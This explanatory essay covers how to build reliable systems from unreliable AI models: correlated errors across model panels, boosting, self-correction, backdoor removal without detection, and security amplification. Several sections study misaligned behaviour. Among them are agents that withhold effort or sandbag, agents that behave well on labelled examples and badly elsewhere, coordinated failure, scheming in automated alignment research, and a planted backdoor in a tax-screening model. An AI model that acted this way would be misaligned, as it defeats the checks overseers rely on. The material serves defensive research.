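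The co-failure rate also depends heavily on the form of the question. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. Guessing may explain much of this difference. If 52 models picked at random among four options, the chance that all would miss the right one is about one in three million. β would then be near zero and the limit near 100%, but no vote could identify the lucky guesses.

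### Models from different companies

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

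Even a clear drop in correlation may not make a pair of models much safer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates ε₁ and ε₂, both accept the same false claim with probability

ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂))

Suppose both error rates are 10%. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the more diverse partner has an error rate of 15%, the joint error is 4.3%, slightly above the original 4.2%.

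Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models with public parameters. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell.

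A consistency check can detect some errors that two models share, even when the right answers are unknown. It presents each model with two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" when x and y are unequal. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses every case in which both models consistently choose the wrong claim.

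Diversity helps more when the models are about equally good. Chen let all 455 trios of 15 models vote on a hard test, and on average a trio scored 10 percentage points below its best member, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples of the same model. At those correlations, a large panel would be worth at most 2.4 independent votes if it used different models and 1.25 if it used repeated samples.

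A model's writing style may predict its errors better than knowing who made it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their replies to 100 open-ended prompts. Two replies with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then removed the effects of the replies' length and mix of characters. On all ten sets of test questions, models that still differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answer, although the relationship was modest. Groups of five models selected for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, but the tests covered only questions with short, definite answers.

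### Errors that change from run to run

The results for panels suggest that models repeat their mistakes, which seems at odds with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that failures become less consistent on long tasks. Longer tasks are usually harder, and that difficulty might have explained the trend, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question were considerably less consistent than the rest, even though their accuracy was similar.

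They then measured what redundancy does to the two parts of the error. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a graduate science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. For a group of E answers, the result followed the theory:

error of the average = bias² + variance/E

Redundancy removes variance but not bias. Similarly, in the formula for correlated votes, one part of the scatter shrinks as votes are added and the other stays. For repeated runs of one model, ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from the question, and the rest comes from the run. In Chen's experiment, samples from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, so about four fifths of the variation came from the question.

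Both findings can be true because they concern different comparisons and tasks. Kohli and Chen mostly compared different models on short questions, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model and found the most inconsistency in long attempts. None of these studies measured how strongly different models' errors correlate on long tasks, which someone designing a team of agents would need to know.

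Bias can also grow while variance makes up a larger share of the error. Suppose an agent's error is 5 units on a short task, of which 4 are bias, and 20 units on a long task, of which 6 are bias. Variance rises from 20% to 70% of the error, but bias, which voting can't remove, also rises from 4 units to 6.

Averaging over many attempts is also harder for agents than for models that answer questions, because an agent that has sent a payment can't always undo it and try again. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for agents for this reason. A system can still vote on each action before taking it, as MAKER does.

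We can't learn much about deliberate misbehaviour from either set of results. Bias includes innocent mistakes, such as those caused by a wrong fact in the training data, and an agent that sabotaged one task in fifty at random would add to the variance. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the training objectives for their tasks were well specified. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias will dominate as models improve.

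The correlations between models have a similar limitation, because the tests gave the models no reason to fail together. If agents coordinated in real use, the limit of 1 − β would still hold, but a β measured on a benchmark would be the wrong value to use.

### Shared mistakes in safety research

Correlated errors can be dangerous without any deliberate misbehaviour. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026), examines a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on making AI safe. Each generation of agents would help people judge whether the next is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. The researchers assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the plan could still end with people confidently releasing a dangerous system.

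In one of their examples, ten research papers each give evidence that the next agent is safe. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, all ten would be misleading in about one in ten million cases. But the papers might all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless without it, then the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. The overall conclusion could therefore be far too confident even if every paper is correct about its own experiments.

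Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons for such correlation. The agents share parameters, training data and any flaws in their training signal. Human reviewers also share biases, and training on their approval leaves mainly the errors they tend to miss. Checking papers in pairs may not expose the problem. Suppose each of three papers is misleading 10% of the time and each pair is misleading together 1% of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be misleading together 1% of the time, ten times the rate under independence.

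The pattern can also change suddenly. For instance, many papers might assume that an AI system can't interfere with its own training, and they would all fail together once a system learned to. Asking an agent to select a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's selection.

This is an argument, not a measurement, and human researchers also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI. Kohli's data offer some indirect support, since panels of people were worth about four to six votes and the models about two on the same questions. However, that estimate treats the human annotators as interchangeable, and labelling sentences is very different from doing research.

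In most sciences, later work exposes shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because a wrong assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

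## Boosting: strong learners from weak ones

A majority vote doesn't change what its voters get wrong. Boosting, a family of machine learning methods, trains voters one after another and puts more weight on the cases that earlier voters got wrong.

Boosting starts from a weak learner. A learning algorithm receives examples with their correct answers, called labels, and returns a rule for answering new cases. For yes-or-no questions, the algorithm is a weak learner with edge γ if it returns a rule that is wrong at most ½ − γ of the time, whatever distribution the examples come from. Random guessing is wrong half the time, so the rule beats chance by at least γ. A strong learner can bring the error as close to zero as its user likes, given enough examples and time.

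Strong learning sounds far more demanding, but Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that any class of problems with a weak learner also has a strong one. The proof calls the weak learner three times. The first call uses the original examples. The second uses a mixture in which the first rule's mistakes make up half the weight, so that the first rule does no better than a coin toss. The third uses only inputs on which the first two rules disagree. If each rule errs on at most a share a of the cases it trained on, a majority vote of the three errs on at most

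3a² − 2a³

This is the formula for three independent voters, but Schapire doesn't assume independence. Suppose a is 10% and the second rule repeats as many of the first rule's mistakes as possible. Both rules are then wrong on 2% of inputs, and they disagree on 8%. The third rule errs on a tenth of the disagreements, which brings the total error to 2.8%. If the second rule repeats none of the first rule's mistakes, the two disagree on 28% of inputs. The third rule errs on a tenth of those, so the total error is again 2.8%.

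Each vote of three can serve as one voter in a larger vote. If the initial rules are wrong 40% of the time, seven levels of voting bring the error below one in a thousand, using up to 2,187 calls to the weak learner.

### AdaBoost round by round

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduced a more economical algorithm, AdaBoost. They derived it from a method for learning over time which of several advisers to trust. AdaBoost gives every training example a weight, and all the weights start equal. In the form that Hsu's lecture notes, *AdaBoost*, use, each round has four steps:

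1. The weak learner receives the weighted examples and returns a rule.
2. AdaBoost adds up the weights of the examples that the rule gets wrong. The sum is the rule's error ε for this round.
3. The rule receives a vote of size ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so more accurate rules count for more.
4. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each wrongly answered example by √((1 − ε)/ε), divides the other weights by the same number, and rescales them all to add up to 1.

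After the last round, the answer to each question is a weighted vote of the rules. The table shows ten examples over three rounds. The first rule is wrong on the three examples in group A, the second on the three in group B, and the third on the four in group C.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of group A | 30% | 50% | 32% |
| Weight of group B | 30% | 21% | 50% |
| Weight of group C | 40% | 29% | 18% |
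| Error of the new rule | 30% | 21% | 18% |
| Size of its vote | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Any two of these votes outweigh the third, so the final vote is right on all ten examples. With the examples weighted equally, the three rules are wrong on 30%, 30% and 40% of them, and a majority vote of independent voters with those error rates would be wrong 26% of the time. Boosting does better here because the reweighting led the rules to make their mistakes on different examples.

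The proof for the general case follows the total weight. If we skip the rescaling, each round multiplies the total by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is below 1 whenever the rule has an edge. An example that the final vote gets wrong has grown at least as much as it has shrunk, so it still has at least its starting weight. The share of wrong examples therefore can't exceed the total weight that remains. If every rule has an edge of at least γ, the training error after T rounds is at most

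(1 − 4γ²)^(T/2) ≤ exp(−2γ²T)

With γ = 0.1, each rule may be wrong on up to 40% of the weight. The right-hand bound is then exp(−0.02T), which falls below one in a thousand after 346 rounds. If the training set has 1,000 examples or fewer, the vote must then be right on all of them, since a single mistake would put its error rate above the bound.

The left-hand bound is the same as the one for T independent voters with error rate ½ − γ. But in boosting we can multiply the factors without assuming independence, because AdaBoost measures each rule's error under weights that reflect all the earlier rules' mistakes.

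### An adversary may choose the rules

The proof doesn't depend on where the rules come from. Even if an adversary saw the current weights and supplied the least useful rule that kept the edge, the bound would still hold. This makes boosting attractive for untrustworthy components, but keeping the edge is a much stronger condition than it looks.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, explain it through a game. One player picks an example and the other picks a rule, and the second player loses a point if the rule is wrong on that example. Both may choose at random. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference which player has to reveal a strategy first:

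(error of the best rule on the hardest weighting of examples) = (share of wrong votes on the worst example under the best weighting of rules)

By the weak learning assumption, the left side is at most ½ − γ, so the right side is too. This means there is a single weighted vote in which at most ½ − γ of the vote is wrong on any example. With γ = 0.1, the correct answer gets at least 60% of the vote on every example. Conversely, if such a vote exists, its rules have an average error of at most ½ − γ under any weighting of the examples, so at least one rule has an error of at most ½ − γ.

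Therefore, if every weighting of the examples gives some rule an edge, a weighted vote of the available rules can answer every example correctly, with a margin. Boosting finds the weights for that vote. If all the rules are wrong on the same example, putting all the weight on that example leaves no rule with an edge, so the co-failure rate β, in Chen's terms, has to be zero.

Boosting needs an edge on hard cases as well as ordinary ones. Schapire cites a proof by Kearns and Valiant that, when all inputs are equally likely, one class of functions can be learned weakly but not strongly. AdaBoost needs the edge only on the weightings it produces, but these put steadily more weight on the hardest cases. A test showing that an agent answers 60% of typical requests correctly establishes the edge only for the first round.

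### A core of inputs that defeats every rule

Suppose an agent answers 95% of inputs correctly and always fails on the other 5%. After the first round, AdaBoost gives those failures half the total weight. If the agent then returns the same rule, it is wrong on half the weight, so its edge is zero and the error stays at 5%. Reversing its answers doesn't help, because the reversed rule has the same weighted error.

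Suppose every small circuit gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that there is then a hard-core set, containing about that fraction of inputs, on which every somewhat smaller circuit does barely better than guessing. Klivans and Servedio (2003) showed in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* that Impagliazzo's construction can be seen as a boosting algorithm.

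Barak, Hardt and Kale use this connection in a simpler proof in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*. They first assume that no hard core exists, so that for every weighting spread over at least a share δ of inputs, some small circuit has an edge γ. Boosting then combines a number of these circuits proportional to (1/γ²) ln(1/δ) into a majority vote that is right on all but a share δ of inputs. If no vote of that size is that accurate, the assumption is false and a hard core exists.

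The same argument applies to the rules that a team of agents can produce. If no vote of manageable size gets the error below 5%, there is a weighting, spread over at least 5% of inputs, under which none of the rules has a useful edge. We can't tell from the theorem whether these inputs are difficult questions or cases that the agents mishandle on purpose. For certain functions, a program can work out its answer on a hard input from its answers on other inputs, but boosting has no such structure to use.

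Coding agents seem to have cores too. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave 55 real software issues to Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model five times with each of three kinds of feedback, making 30 runs per issue. In every round, all 30 runs failed on at least one issue, and most runs failed on each of 23 issues (42%). An average run failed on 36%, so a majority vote would have done no better than a single run. All the runs used models from one company, and more varied agents might share fewer failures.

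They also prove a limit on repeatedly consulting the same pool. If the best possible weighted vote of the pool still has error ε₀, the pool can keep an edge γ for at most ln(1/ε₀)/(2γ²) rounds. With ε₀ at 5.2%, the co-failure rate of Chen's 67 models, a pool could keep an edge of 0.1 for at most about 148 rounds. After that, progress would require accepting a smaller edge or adding a new member that can solve some of the remaining problems.

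An edge is also harder to obtain when the agent has to write something than when it answers yes or no. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, so a coding agent can be far better than chance and still fail more than half the time. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked for further revisions of attempts that could still improve, the first extra round improved 42% of Sonnet's attempts and 16% of Haiku's, and the third improved 22% and 9%. These figures count improved drafts rather than solved tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about boosting's edge, but they make it doubtful that repeated revision by one model would supply it.

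### Missing and corrupted labels

AdaBoost relies on correct labels as its trusted check. The weak learner trains on them, and the algorithm uses them to compute each rule's error, its voting weight and the next weights on the examples. For many of the tasks where alignment matters most, such as deciding whether a long research plan contains a hidden flaw, nobody has such labels. A developer could use verdicts from human or AI reviewers instead, but boosting would then produce a vote that agrees with the reviewers, including where an agent has fooled them.

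Boosting also puts extra weight on wrong labels, because it can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a hard one. Suppose every rule has a 40% error rate and always gives the true answer to a mislabelled example. AdaBoost counts this as a mistake and multiplies the example's weight by 1.25 each round. After 20 rounds, the weight has grown 87-fold. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the mislabelled examples could then hold about 9% of the total weight.

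Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that malicious noise limits how accurate any learning algorithm can be. In their model, an adversary replaces a share η of the training examples with anything it likes. No algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), except on the most trivial problems. To see why, suppose η is 1% and two candidate rules disagree only about one drug, which comes up in 1.01% of cases. Genuine examples about the drug make up 99% of 1.01%, or 1% of the data. The adversary fills its own 1% with the same question and the opposite answer. The learner sees both answers equally often and can't tell which is right, so it risks being wrong on all 1.01% of cases.

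A boosting algorithm can at least avoid magnifying the damage from corrupt labels. Servedio developed smooth boosting in the early 2000s to do this by capping the weight of each example, so that the corrupted ones can never dominate. The algorithm of Barak and colleagues has such a cap and needs about as many rounds as AdaBoost. With δ set to 5%, no example can have more than 20 times its starting weight, so if 0.1% of the labels are corrupt, they never have more than 2% of the total weight. A rule with an edge of 0.1 against the true answers then has an edge of at least 0.08 against the recorded ones, provided the weak learner can cope with a few bad labels.

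In exchange, smooth boosting allows errors on a δ fraction of the examples. That is reasonable if those examples are mostly mislabelled. But if an agent has a backdoor or some other small set of inputs on which it behaves badly, its failures can fall within that fraction, and the guarantee would still hold. Lowering δ protects against rare failures but makes the algorithm more sensitive to bad labels.

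Even random labelling errors can ruin the most common kind of boosting. Long and Servedio proved this in 2008 for algorithms that, like AdaBoost, minimise a convex penalty, meaning one whose slope never decreases as the vote on an example gets more wrong. For any rate of random label flips below one half, however small, they constructed a data set that such an algorithm learns perfectly from clean labels but gets only half right when trained with the flips. The data sets are artificial, and a different type of booster that they had designed earlier tolerates random flips. Still, the result rules out a general guarantee that AdaBoost will work when labels are only mostly right.

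An agent already at work may have no labels for its current task. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies a substitute in which one model proposes several solutions and another compares them in pairs. If the comparing model prefers a good candidate to a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ, the majority of r comparisons of the same pair is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). This resembles the boosting bound, but the proof assumes that the repeated comparisons are independent and that the edge σ holds for every pair of a good and a bad candidate.

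On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the issues. The selection procedure raised this to 76.4%, close to the 79.0% on which at least one of eight attempts was correct. In a test with Qwen3.6-27B as the comparing model, providing more of the surrounding code raised its average edge from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the possible gain it captured from 24% to 40%. If those edges held on every pair, reducing the error bound for one comparison to one in a thousand would take 2,159 repetitions at an edge of 0.04 and 427 at 0.09.

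Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that generating more candidates can't replace this information. In their example, exactly one of M possible actions is bad, and the model proposes all of them equally often. With M = 100, 99% of proposals are good, but more sampling alone can't reveal which action to avoid.

### Agents that withhold effort

A partially aligned agent might recognise that the examples have become unusually difficult and stop trying. If the labels are correct, this slows boosting without corrupting the result on the training examples, because a rule with no edge gets no vote and leaves the weights unchanged. An agent that cooperates in one round out of ten, each time with an edge of 0.1, would reach the one-in-a-thousand bound after 3,460 rounds instead of 346.

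A shrinking edge can do more damage. The bound depends on the sum of the squared edges. If an agent's edge is 0.1 in the first round, 0.05 in the second, 0.033 in the third and so on, the agent always does better than chance, but the bound never falls below 96%. The measured edges show that progress has stalled but not why. Freund and Schapire expect a learner's error to rise as the weights move away from the original distribution even when nothing is wrong, so a falling edge is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

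An agent could also cooperate on the labelled examples and misbehave elsewhere. In the extreme case, it returns a rule that has memorised every training example and gives wrong answers to everything else, so the training error is zero after one round. Learning theory excludes such rules by requiring all rules to come from a simple family. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If the rules have VC dimension 10, Freund and Schapire show that a vote of 346 of them has VC dimension at most about 75,000. Under the general bound they quote, it would take roughly 300 million examples to guarantee that training error and true error differ by less than ten percentage points.

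Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, but a large language model is also far more complex than a family with VC dimension 10. A more practical safeguard is to have someone label a random sample of real cases, drawn after the system has answered them so that the agent can't know in advance which cases will be in it. This still requires trustworthy labels, and it could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million cases.

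### Learning theory for agents and alignment

Several papers from 2026 try to extend these ideas, and they differ mainly in which assumptions they keep. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) stays closest to ordinary boosting. Its learner has examples with correct final answers and can request written reasoning for some of them. All the reasoning in a round comes from one source, but the source may change between rounds, even in response to what has happened so far. Each source needs to provide only enough reasoning for the learner to find a weak rule, and boosting combines these rules. The method can therefore tolerate very different reasoners, but it still depends on correct final answers.

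Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply boosting to requirements instead of examples. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory in which Schapire worked. It describes what people want as a large collection of requirements, each with a way of scoring mistakes, a distribution of cases and a maximum average score. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. The aim is to minimise the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement, so smoother routine driving can't make up for collisions.

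Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's algorithm, proxy-boosting, starts with equal weights on a sample of requirements. In each round, it trains a model on the weighted mixture, tests the model on fresh cases, and increases the weight of the requirements the model did badly on. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time someone uses it. They prove that this system will very probably meet every requirement in the sample, assuming that some single model satisfies nearly all requirements by a margin and that training comes close to the best possible model for every weighting that arises. The second assumption corresponds to the weak learner's guarantee, and an agent that resists training on certain requirements would violate it.

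The guarantee can require training a very large number of models, one per round. Let ρ be the room to spare, less the training procedure's shortfall. For n requirements and a failure probability δ, the theorem requires 32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ² rounds. With 1,000 requirements, δ = 1% and ρ = 0.1, that is 36,845 models. Scores can't be negative, so the room to spare can't exceed the strictest threshold. If one requirement allows mistakes in only 0.1% of cases, ρ is at most 0.001 and the theorem requires at least 368 million models. Fewer may be enough in practice, and designers can reduce the number required by testing rare dangers on a distribution where they are common. The guarantee also covers only the average over the trained models, so a system in which one model in twenty always fails can still meet a requirement that tolerates failure in 10% of cases.

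A system that meets the sampled requirements may not meet others, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner would have to see. They offer a way to check a finished model. For example, a developer could draw 600 new requirements and test 35 cases of each. A model that violates more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1 would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The check works only if the new requirements come from the same population as the ones that matter, and if the model behaves in the tests as it would in use.

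The assumption that some available model satisfies the requirements is a form of realizability, meaning that the learner's set of candidates contains a correct one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) calls this assumption especially questionable when several agents learn about each other. Each agent's candidates would have to include an accurate description of the others, which are also learning, and this can fail for at least one of them. The usual alternative, agnostic learning, guarantees only performance close to that of the best candidate, and it is often computationally intractable even where learning under realizability is easy. The paper instead develops robust bandits, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's framework for learning when no candidate describes the environment exactly.

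## From good on most inputs to good on every input

Boosting can't correct errors on a core of inputs where every available rule fails. Asking the same question again doesn't help either, because every copy of the agent fails on it. But for some tasks, we can work out the answer to a question the agent gets wrong from its answers to other questions. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced this method, which they called self-correction, in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990).

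The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose a program P is meant to compute f but is wrong on 1% of inputs. To find f(x), the self-corrector draws a random number r and computes

P(x + r) − P(r)

If both answers are right, this equals f(x + r) − f(r), which is f(x).

For example, let f(x) be the last three digits of 3x, where x is a whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose P is wrong on ten of these 1,000 inputs, including 250. To find f(250) without asking P about 250, the corrector draws r = 613, asks about 863 and 613, and receives 589 and 839. It subtracts 839 from 589 to get −250, then adds 1,000 to get 750, which is the correct value of f(250).

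As r runs through its 1,000 possible values, x + r also takes every value exactly once. So ten values of r make the first query a bad input, and ten make the second one bad. At most 20 of the 1,000 values can spoil the result, so each try fails at most 2% of the time. This bound holds even though the two queries are not independent.

The corrector can repeat the procedure with fresh random numbers and take a majority vote. Three tries reduce the error to 3(0.02)² − 2(0.02)³, or about 0.12%, and eleven reduce it to less than one in a million. The tries are independent, however the program's errors are related, because the corrector draws the random numbers itself.

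The location of the bad inputs no longer matters, because the count of 20 would be the same even if an attacker chose all ten and x. To make a single try fail more than half the time, the attacker would have to corrupt more than a quarter of all inputs, which even a small random test would reveal. In effect, self-correction turns bad inputs into random lapses, which voting can remove.

### Other functions, and testing without an answer key

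This method relies on random self-reducibility. A function f has this property if we can easily compute f(x) from the values of f at a few other inputs, each of which is random when taken by itself. If an attempt queries the program at c such inputs, it fails at most c times as often as the program does on random inputs.

To correct a program that multiplies, the corrector splits each number into two random parts, has the program multiply each part of one number by each part of the other, and adds the four products (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). If the program is wrong on one pair of numbers in 16, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million then takes 166 tries, or 664 calls to the program.

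Programs that compute polynomials can be corrected too, provided the arithmetic wraps around as in the example. Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe the standard method in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*. The corrector draws a random line through x and asks the program for the polynomial's values at d + 1 other points on it, where d is the polynomial's degree. If they are all correct, these values determine the polynomial on the whole line, including at x. With degree five and a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, each try uses six values and so fails at most 6% of the time.

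All of this assumes that the program is right on most inputs. Boosting needed correct labels to establish something similar, but for these functions a tester can check it without labels. The tester draws random a and b and checks whether P(a + b) equals P(a) + P(b). A program that always answers 0 would pass, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to the input changes the output by the right amount. Warmbrand's tester for multiplication modulo a number nearly always passes a program wrong on at most one input in 864, and nearly always fails one wrong on at least one in 16. The only code that has to be trusted is a short piece that draws random numbers, adds and compares.

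### The limits of self-correction

Most tasks people give AI agents have no known structure of this kind. For example, there is no known way to work out the summary of one contract from an agent's summaries of random contracts.

Some well-defined mathematical problems probably lack the structure as well. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles, have no random self-reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. This doesn't quite rule out self-correction. Every random self-reducible function is self-correctable, but according to *On Coherence, Random-Self-Reducibility, and Self-Correction* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 1996), it was unknown whether every self-correctable function is random self-reducible.

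The error rate also has to hold for the random queries. An agent that is right on 99% of the requests people send might do much worse on random ones, which may be unlike any it has handled before.

The program's answer to each query must also not depend on the other queries. Neither 613 nor 863 gives any information about 250 by itself, but a program that stores the first number can subtract it from the second and give a wrong answer whenever the difference is 250. Every try at 250 would then fail, while the corrector would still give the right answer on all other inputs.

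*Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers* (Kilian and Rubinfeld, 1992) bounds how much a little memory can help a program cheat. It studies procedures that question a program and then accept or reject its claim. Suppose someone erases all but s bits of the program's memory t times during the questioning. The program's chance of getting a false claim accepted is then at most 2^(st) times that of the best program with no memory. In the proof, a program without memory guesses the missing bits and gets them right with probability 1/2^(st).

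With ten bits and three erasures, the factor is about a billion. If a program without memory could fool the questioner once in a trillion attempts, this program with memory could fool it at most about once in a thousand. A page of notes contains thousands of bits, which makes the bound useless. A designer who wants to self-correct an AI agent should therefore send each query to a fresh session with no shared files. Copies of the same model would still make the same mistakes, but they couldn't work out x, because each would receive only one random number.

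### Removing backdoors without finding them

A backdoor is a set of bad inputs that somebody chose on purpose. Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers showed in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes hide one so well that detecting it would require breaking standard encryption. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use self-correction to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes even germs you can't see.

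In their example, a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. It is 90% accurate, but the supplier has built it to approve any return with a certain tiny change, perhaps in how the address is abbreviated. The supplier can then sell this service to tax evaders.

The defence aims to give essentially the same answers as a clean model that the defender specifies without input from the supplier. The clean model may still make ordinary mistakes. The guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample. Its only other assumptions are about the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

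One method applies when the inputs are lists of yes-or-no features and every combination is equally likely. We can write any rule about such features as a weighted sum of patterns, each recording whether the number of features present in some group is odd or even. Suppose a return is fraudulent exactly when two particular boxes are ticked. This rule is a weighted sum of just four patterns, each with weight ½ or −½.

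A pattern's weight is an average over all possible returns, so changing the answers on a few returns has little effect on it. For this rule, the theorem covers models that are wrong on at most one return in 576. Errors this rare can't hide any of the four patterns or make another look important. A standard algorithm finds the patterns with large weights by querying the model, and it almost always returns the same four whatever the attacker did. The defender then re-estimates their weights from correctly labelled examples. The suspect model is still useful because finding the relevant features from random examples alone can be much harder.

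A second method handles numerical predictions that are nearly linear. Here P(x + r) − P(r) fails because real data have limits, so if x is close to the largest possible value, x + r may lie outside the range on which the model works. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line with x, each of which is, by itself, uniformly random within the allowed region. They draw a straight line through the model's answers at those points and extend it to x to get an estimate. They repeat this several times and take the median estimate.

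Extending the line magnifies small errors. When there are many features, almost all random points lie near the edge of the region, so the two points are usually close together and far from x. A slight error at either point can then cause a large error at x. With n features, the theorem requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. If the final answer had to predict a house's price from 100 features to within $10,000, the supplied model would have to be accurate to within $5 on most houses.

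The attacker can still push the answer up or down within that $10,000. If the defender has some labelled examples and the noise in them is harmless, a refined version of the method removes any systematic push and magnifies errors somewhat less. For polynomials, the magnification grows very quickly with the degree, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is largely unavoidable for methods of this type.

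A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, queries the model at points close to x and combines the answers. It fails against backdoors because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x without noticeably lowering average accuracy. Similarly, asking a language model ten paraphrases of a question may give little protection, since one backdoor could cover them all.

The true answers must have some structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if they follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting a similar number of fresh examples. They describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether broader kinds of real-world data have suitable structure. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which constructs such backdoors for image classifiers, recommends that future work prioritise defences that don't depend on identifying the backdoor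 first.

### Security amplification

In 2016, Christiano asked for a similar gain on general tasks. He was concerned about weaknesses that AI systems inherit from people. A person may give in to a threat or fall for a trick, and a model trained to imitate people or win their approval can learn to do the same. A system that searches hard for whatever earns approval is likely to find these weaknesses.

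He distinguished reliability amplification, which lowers the probability of failure on a given input, from security amplification, which makes it harder to find inputs on which that probability is unacceptably high. He preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input, because the share of inputs that are bad can be misleading. An agent with only one bad input in a trillion is still insecure if anyone can construct that input in a minute. Conversely, the number of bad inputs hardly matters if finding one would take longer than any attacker has.

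The plan was to alternate two steps. The first builds a slower but more secure system out of many copies of an agent, and the second trains a new, fast agent to imitate that system. If each round tripled the work an attacker had to do, ten rounds would multiply it by about 59,000. The process would remove only the weaknesses that came from people. Training could introduce new ones, which would need a separate solution.

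Christiano's candidate for the first step was meta-execution, in which no copy of the agent sees the whole input. Each copy sees a short message with pointers to other messages, and decides what to ask about them. One copy might learn only that it has "a sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer. Each word goes to a separate copy, which sees only that word and can answer questions about it. The copies gradually build a description of the sentence's meaning, such as "the claim that [x] has property [y]", then decide what to do in further small steps.

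An attacker controls the input but not how the copies choose to describe it to each other. Christiano hoped that the attacker would need to do extra work to overcome those choices. In self-correction, the attacker has no influence over any single query, because each one is uniformly random. But in meta-execution, the attacker has some influence over almost every message, and Christiano had no theorem that limits this influence.

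His first example is an agent that fails badly whenever it reads a magic phrase, "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one copy would see "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire", so none would read the whole phrase. He then considered a harder case, in which the agent fails even if it merely thinks of the phrase. The copies don't know which words are dangerous, but they can vary their wording at random, so no particular unusual phrase is likely to come up. The attacker would then have to construct a situation that leads the copies to produce the phrase.

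Large computations would still produce the trigger phrase occasionally. If 10,000 copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, about 1% of runs go wrong. These failures are random, so a vote over several runs would make them rare. If the trigger were a common phrase such as "one more", Christiano thought the agent would be too insecure to begin with.

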